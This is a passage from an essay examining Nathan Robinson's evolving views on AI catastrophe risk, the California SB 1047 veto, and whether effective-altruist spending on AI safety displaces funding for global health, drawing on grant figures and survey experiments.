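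These people know the systems better than almost anyone, but Hubinger's figure is still a personal judgement, and Robinson could fairly ask where it came from. If it were right, it would matter even to someone who cares only about people alive today, because a 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade means more than 800 million expected deaths.

Many writers on the left think warnings about AI are advertising. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour argues that a technology powerful enough to destroy humanity also seems to deserve unprecedented investment. Philip Ball's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* likewise treats the extinction story as one the industry has imposed.

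Lovely had answered this in his interview with Robinson. He granted that the theory has some truth, but pointed out that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used to joke that AI would probably end the world, then talked much less about the downside as he came closer to power and profit. If warnings of doom were good marketing, Altman should have made more of them. Coxon's case also fits the theory poorly, since he left his job. And a warning can be true even if a company profits from it.

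Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, is just as sure that AI will not exterminate humanity, but thinks the idea of extermination may help build a movement against big technology companies. Franzen fears people who use AI to oppress and kill other people more than he fears AI itself. Robinson's later position is close to both.

### Robinson in 2023: the problem is capitalism

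Robinson returned to the subject in March 2023, about four months after ChatGPT's release, in a Jacobin essay, *The Problem With AI Is the Problem With Capitalism*. He now wrote that image generators "appear to be genuinely creative," which is hard to reconcile with his earlier insistence that AI is unintelligent. He was briefer and more polite about superintelligence. He had called the argument about it stupid the previous September, but now wrote that Larson, Noam Chomsky and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had convincingly shown the fear to be "overstated," at least in the near term.

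Most of the essay is about work. Robinson argues that artists fear AI because they have to sell their art to live, not because a machine might be better at it. Chess players, after all, didn't give up when the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. In Jacobin, he writes that he would love a machine to edit magazine articles while he sat on the beach, but he makes his living by editing them. So he proposes an "automation pension" for anyone whose job a machine takes over, which would make people hope to have their own jobs automated.

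He attributes the other dangers to the same cause. AI may produce terrible new weapons because the world is made up of militarized states, and it will help companies trick their customers because deception is profitable. Under a different economic and political system, he writes, "few of the risks would be so grave."

That is persuasive about jobs and fraud, but much less so about loss of control, because a socialist government that built a system it could not switch off would have the same problem as a corporation. Robinson might answer that such a government would have less reason to hurry, but it would still have rivals abroad. Lovely later told him that competition between countries could be even more frightening than competition between companies.

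### Robinson in 2024: "massive risk or colossal risk"

Robinson gave his fullest statement on catastrophe in his conversation with Lovely in late 2024. He no longer treats the danger as a distraction. He says even sceptics must concede that AI brings "enormous risks," and that the open question is whether it brings "massive risk or colossal risk." War frightens him most in the near term. After watching Elon Musk demonstrate a humanoid robot, he imagined someone arming it and ordering it to exterminate a village, which it would do without moral qualms.

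He was also alarmed that AI might help a lone killer. Humanity is a little safer, he argues, because a malicious person in a garage cannot easily make a virus that causes a pandemic, but someone whose computer did the thinking of 100,000 scientists might be able to. In 2022 he had mentioned in passing that AI would make dangerous weapons easier to produce, and here he treats that danger as a possible global catastrophe.

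In both of these examples the machine does what a person tells it. Lovely also raised the possibility that humans might lose control of a system more capable than they are and end up like an anthill in the way of a dam. Robinson did not say whether he found this plausible. He turned to California politics and said that people in power needed to understand they were dealing with "something that is quite real and dangerous," which may or may not have included a takeover.

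He comes closest to revising his old view when he tells Lovely that ChatGPT's arrival has helped him see why someone would focus so much on the downsides of AI. He never mentions *Defective Altruism* in the interview, and he withdraws none of its claims there or in the Jacobin essay. But he accepts a kind of reasoning he used to mock. There are "few downsides to taking safety seriously," he says, because if the risks never materialize, so much the better. Lovely replies that the companies do see a downside, since they believe slowing down would let China overtake them.

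### The California bill

Robinson and Lovely discussed Governor Gavin Newsom's September 2024 veto of the California bill SB 1047. According to KQED, the bill would have made AI developers submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could have held them liable if models under their direct control caused harm or imminent threats to public safety. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund co-sponsored the bill, and its policy counsel, Nathan Calvin, warned in a California State Senate press release that catastrophic threats from AI "may materialize quickly."

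Newsom objected that the bill set strict standards for "even the most basic functions" of a large system, Fortune (2024) reported. He preferred rules for AI used in high-risk settings, and he had just signed 17 other AI bills, including measures on election deepfakes and watermarks. In his veto message, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Newsom praised proposals that dealt with "current, rapidly evolving risks," such as misinformation and disruption at work.

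These are much the same harms that Robinson wanted people to concentrate on in 2022. Newsom signed bills against present harms and vetoed the one meant to prevent catastrophe, and Robinson criticized him for it. He told Lovely that the governor did not understand the technology and was "pretty blasé" about its risks. Not all of the bill's supporters accepted that the dangers it addressed were hypothetical. One state senator told KQED that people were trying to cause these harms "today."

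Robinson could support the bill without changing his politics, because it would have made companies answer to the state. Jacobin's *With Newsom's Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy* (2024) blamed the veto on pressure from an industry that did not want to be liable for the harm its models cause. Robinson told Lovely that when the profit motive creates an enormous risk, basically only the state can control a company, except perhaps a militant union. When Lovely described an agreement between the United States and China as utopian, Robinson disagreed, since American governments had made arms control treaties with the Soviet Union.

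Lovely's best evidence that companies will not restrain themselves comes from OpenAI. In July 2023 the company set up a team to work out, within four years, how to align a superintelligent system with human values, and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had at the time. OpenAI disbanded the team about a year later. Both leaders left, one complaining that the company had put products ahead of safety, and Lovely cited a report that the team never received the promised computing power. Robinson's suspicion of private companies is therefore a reason for him to take AI risk more seriously, because they are badly placed to manage the danger if it is real.

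### The magazine's position in 2026

In 2026 Robinson's magazine published *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn't Exist*. Its summary says that AI clearly risks many kinds of catastrophic harm, "whether or not it will bring about our extinction," and asks why "ruthless private companies" should have such power over the human future.

The headline takes a harder line than Robinson did with Lovely, when he spoke of finding a path toward the "safe continuation" of AI's development. Its position also doesn't depend on whether the companies' warnings are sincere, because an executive who believes them shouldn't be building the product, and one who doesn't is frightening the public for money. In 2022 Robinson treated belief in an AI takeover as a reason to laugh at the believer. His magazine now treats the same belief, when the people building AI hold it, as a reason to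 stop them, whether or not they are right.

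## Does AI-safety work take money, people and attention from those suffering now?

Someone who thinks AI could be catastrophic might still share Robinson's other complaint, that effective altruists spend money and talent on AI safety when poor people need them more. The strength of this complaint depends on how much of the money, labor and time spent on AI safety would otherwise have gone to people in need now.

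In *Defective Altruism*, Robinson says little about money. He mentions $46 billion in commitments, but that sum was for every effective altruist cause, including malaria nets, and he gives no figure for AI safety. He also calls the movement a "billionaire-funded cult" and cites Gebru's view that Silicon Valley raises hundreds of millions of dollars so that rich people can think they are saving the world. His main charge is that the movement is trying to "divert bright young idealists" who might do some good in grassroots movements.

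### Grants to AI safety and to health

The movement's main funder is Coefficient Giving, which called itself Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a project of GiveWell, and most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Táíwò and Stein complain in *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?* that in 2021 Open Philanthropy gave $80 million to the study of AI risk but only $30 million to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. That comparison leaves out the other health charities. Open Philanthropy (2021) announced $300 million that year for programmes GiveWell recommends, nearly four times what it spent on AI.

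By 2024 the order had reversed. The figures below come from the funder, except Táíwò and Stein's $80 million, which may be based on a slightly different count of AI grants.

| Year | AI safety | GiveWell's recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $80 million | $300 million |
| 2024 | $168 million | $100 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $100 million |
| 2026 | over $1 billion (expected) | $1 billion |

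The later AI figures, from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), cover technical research, security and building up the field. GiveWell's recommendations account for only part of the health money. Coefficient Giving approved more than $400 million in grants for people and farm animals in 2025, according to its *Cool Things Our Global Health & Wellbeing Grantees Accomplished in 2025* (2026).

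The drop from $300 million to $100 million is the best evidence that AI-safety work takes money from people suffering now. Open Philanthropy had tentatively planned to give $500 million a year to GiveWell's recommendations in 2022 and 2023. It committed $350 million in 2022, then switched in October 2023 to $100 million a year for three years. It explained that its assets had fallen by about a third since the end of 2021, and that it had found other health and policy work with high returns. But it was also reconsidering how to divide its money between health and global catastrophic risks, which include AI and pandemics, partly because it saw more good ways to reduce those risks.

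So by the funder's own account there was some displacement, though it didn't say how much. The cut from the 2022 level was $250 million a year. If the shift toward catastrophic risks explains even a tenth of that, it cost health programmes $25 million a year, enough to prevent about 5,000 deaths at $5,000 per death prevented. GiveWell had also expected to raise $421 million from other donors in 2024 but raised $307 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025).

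GiveWell lost so much because Open Philanthropy sets its budgets by aiming to fund whatever does more good per dollar than a minimum it calls the "bar." Other donors already pay for many of GiveWell's best programmes, so Open Philanthropy's money mostly goes to programmes closer to the bar, which are the first to lose funding when the bar rises. Money can therefore move from malaria nets to a promising new field without anyone deciding that nets matter less.

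Slower growth in health grants could also be a sign of displacement, but GiveWell's grants grew slowly in a year when its fundraising rose sharply. GiveWell directed $427 million to programmes in its 2025 reporting year, only 8 percent more than the year before, while Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety more than doubled. Yet GiveWell (2026) also reports raising $616 million, an increase of 49 percent, so donors as a whole were not abandoning it for AI. Individual donors gave $516 million of that, according to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025* (2026), and Coefficient Giving gave $100 million.

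### AI wealth and the surge of 2026

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving raised that year's commitment to GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. If AI-safety spending simply displaced health spending, we wouldn't expect both to grow so quickly. Expectations about AI even helped the health budget. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains that advanced AI, if people manage it safely, could make the world so much richer that it will need less health aid later, which is a reason to spend the health money sooner.

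They call this a secondary reason, however, and describe the increase as a "one-off surge rather than a new steady state." Their main reason is that they expect far more money to arrive. *Eric Dalva's quick takes*, posted on an effective altruist forum, called the decision a bad one, arguing that AI and several other causes were likely to bring much higher returns over ten years.

Much of the new money would come from AI companies. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, cites an estimate from May that Anthropic and OpenAI's planned stock market listings would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. If the owners gave away a tenth of that each year, they would give nearly $40 billion a year.

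A donation to AI safety from an Anthropic employee may displace very little, because the employee might never have given the money to malaria nets. The same wealth may also pay for many nets, but health programmes would then depend on the share prices of AI companies. Coefficient Giving counts this among its risks, warning of "extremely volatile assets." When its own assets fell before 2023, it made a large cut to its funding for GiveWell's recommendations, and it could have to do so again.

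Robinson's objection to billionaires also gets stronger. Táíwò and Stein point out that philanthropists can withhold money from any organisation that strays from their wishes, and this applies to a malaria charity as much as to an AI laboratory. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that the organisation still faces "some zero-sum budget decisions," even in a year of growth. In such decisions, one cause gets money only if another doesn't, and the people who need malaria nets have no vote.

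### Who goes to work on AI

AI safety is now shorter of people than of money. Coefficient Giving says that a shortage of staff time is the main limit on its own impact, and that the field has more promising projects than people to work on them. If AI-safety work is diverting resources from present suffering in 2026, it is therefore more likely to be diverting people than money, and the loss of people was Robinson's main fear.

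Career advice to young people has changed accordingly. In 2025, 80,000 Hours announced that it would focus on helping people make the arrival of human-level AI go well, because it thought most of the best opportunities to do good were now there. It kept its older material on other causes online, but the new focus strongly pushes students who want to do good and haven't chosen a cause toward working on AI.

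Robinson offers no evidence that the student would otherwise have joined a union or a climate campaign, and many of the recruits seem unlikely to have done so. MATS, a training programme that Coefficient Giving has supported since 2019, began as a student project to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. It reports that over 80 percent of its alumni now work in the field full-time. Coefficient Giving has also approved $10 million to help start an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, and it is looking for people at AI companies who might found new organisations. Efforts like these probably draw more people from mathematics and the software industry than from the labour movement.

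AI-safety work has more clearly drawn away people who were already working for the poor, such as Karnofsky. Berger's attention has also shifted. Berger spent most of a decade on health and American policy, and at first doubted that AI work was as important or as feasible as colleagues believed, but the 2025 letter is largely about AI.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other worries

Robinson complained that, "worst of all", stories about AI takeover distract people from the real harms of computing. Hoes and Gilardi tested whether this happens to ordinary readers in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

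One group read five headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone wouldn't affect the results. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how serious they would be.

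The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, and in the first study, their readers rated AI as slightly more capable of causing such harms. People thought immediate harms were more likely than extinction, whatever they had read.

The second study gives Robinson some support. The extinction headlines lowered people's ratings of the severity of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the large number of hypotheses, the effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not reappear in the larger third study. "No consistent evidence of distraction" would be a fairer title than the one Hoes and Gilardi chose. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not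 substitutes* goes further, concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true."

A handful of headlines in one survey is also very different from years of news coverage. The participants came from a paid survey site and were not deciding what to fund, regulate or put on a front page. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against individuals being distracted, but don't show what happens to funding and political agendas.

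The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the distraction happens in institutions. In a 2024 blog post, he argued that AI companies talk about existential risk to look safety-minded, which eases the pressure on them over harms they already cause, and that politicians use it to draw attention away from their own failures. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reply to several versions of this argument in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. They find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the boom in AI investment and think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They also note that extra investment could pay for work on both kinds of harm. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, but the point about missing evidence is fair. Proponents of work on extinction risk also lack evidence, since nobody has shown that institutions are not distracted.

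In Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026), Branko Marcetic describes present dangers of AI that people might be overlooking. He cites a CNN report about an American military analyst who used a chatbot to research the cargo of a Chinese ship. The chatbot falsely said the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and military planes had already taken off when officials noticed the error and called off the operation. Marcetic also says that trust in an AI targeting tool contributed to the deaths of scores of Iranian schoolgirls in an American strike.

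Marcetic thinks people are so fixated on superintelligence that they forget harms like these. But CNN, one of his sources, published the ship story in the middle of the September debate over extinction, which suggests that the press, at least, hadn't forgotten them. He also calls that incident dangerous partly because a war between the United States and China could go nuclear and threaten humanity. He and the people he criticizes could agree on keeping unreliable AI away from decisions about war.

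### Counting only people alive today

An AI takeover could kill the people alive today, including the poor people Robinson wants to help, so the case for AI safety does not depend on the welfare of future generations. By a rough calculation, even a small reduction in that risk would justify the spending.

In 2023 Open Philanthropy cited GiveWell's estimate that its top charities prevent a death for around $5,000. That still looks about right, since GiveWell expects the $427 million it directed in 2025 to save about 86,000 lives. At $5,000 each, $1 billion would save 200,000 people, or 0.0025 percent of the 8 billion alive. So $1 billion spent on AI safety would save as many people, on average, if it reduced the chance of extinction by 0.0025 percentage points, for example from 2 percent to 1.9975 percent.

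The target is approximate. Bednets mostly save small children, who have more years ahead of them than the average person, and a takeover in 60 years would kill far fewer of the people alive now. Health programmes may also save fewer people per dollar as their budgets grow. Coefficient Giving speaks of "tens of thousands" of extra children surviving because of more money for GiveWell, which is well short of 200,000.

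If, on Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, the chance of catastrophe is 0.1 percent and $1 billion removes 1 percent of that risk, the money saves 80,000 of the people now alive, fewer than half as many as the health charities would save. AI safety then does more good only if future generations are counted. But if the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent, the median answer from one group of researchers in the AI Impacts survey, the same spending saves 4 million people now alive, far more than the health charities would. If $1 billion still removes 1 percent of the risk, the two save equal numbers when the chance of catastrophe is 0.25 percent.

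Nobody has measured the 1 percent, or knows how to. Thorstad has long argued that estimates of existential risk rest on too little evidence, and estimating how much a grant reduces the risk requires even more. His *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* disputes a different part of the longtermist case. Saving humanity from AI secures an enormous future only if nothing else ends that future soon afterwards. With a constant 10 percent chance of extinction each century, for instance, humanity could expect to last about ten centuries, not millions. This greatly reduces the longtermist's multiplier, but it doesn't affect a calculation that counts only people alive today. Critics of that calculation have to rely on the lack of evidence.

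Measurement is a serious problem even in health philanthropy. In 2025, researchers at Coefficient Giving and GiveWell separately assessed a set of Coefficient Giving's grants, many of them for policy work and research. Coefficient Giving's researchers rated the grants about three times as cost-effective as GiveWell's did. GiveWell warned that estimates for speculative work are "highly sensitive to very hard-to-estimate assumptions." The two organisations are friendly, use similar methods and work on familiar problems. A threefold error would reverse the result of Greaves and MacAskill's cautious calculation, and errors about AI could be much larger.

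But an unmeasured benefit can still be real. A donor who insists on measurable results has a good reason to choose bednets over AI safety, but would also have to choose them over the socialist movement, whose effects are just as hard to measure.

### Charity or systemic change

Robinson's alternative to AI safety is political struggle rather than more bednets. Berkey has argued that effective altruists can take up systemic change themselves if it does more good than charity. In *Defective Altruism*, Robinson accepts the logic but says he is criticising "the actually-existing Effective Altruism movement." In his view, its intellectuals and organisations mostly discuss where the wealthy should donate and which subjects their own think tanks should study.

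Coefficient Giving has been more political than that description suggests. According to Berger's letter, it was the earliest major funder of the campaign to let American cities build more housing, which has since won changes to the law in New York and California. It has also won better conditions for farm animals by funding campaigns against corporations, and it recently hired someone to lead its AI policy work in Washington. These are attempts to change institutions, although a foundation chooses the causes and pays the staff.

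Berger defended that approach in the interview with Smith, saying that philanthropy is well suited to causes with a strong ethical argument that may never persuade half the voters. Asked why Coefficient Giving doesn't spend more on protecting American democracy, Berger replied that the problem is less neglected than others. Robinson wants people to join large movements and "add your small drop to the bucket," but a cause becomes less neglected as more people join. An effective altruist could still decide that a mass movement was worth joining, as Berkey says, but would have to give much less weight to neglectedness than Coefficient Giving, effective altruism's main funder, does.
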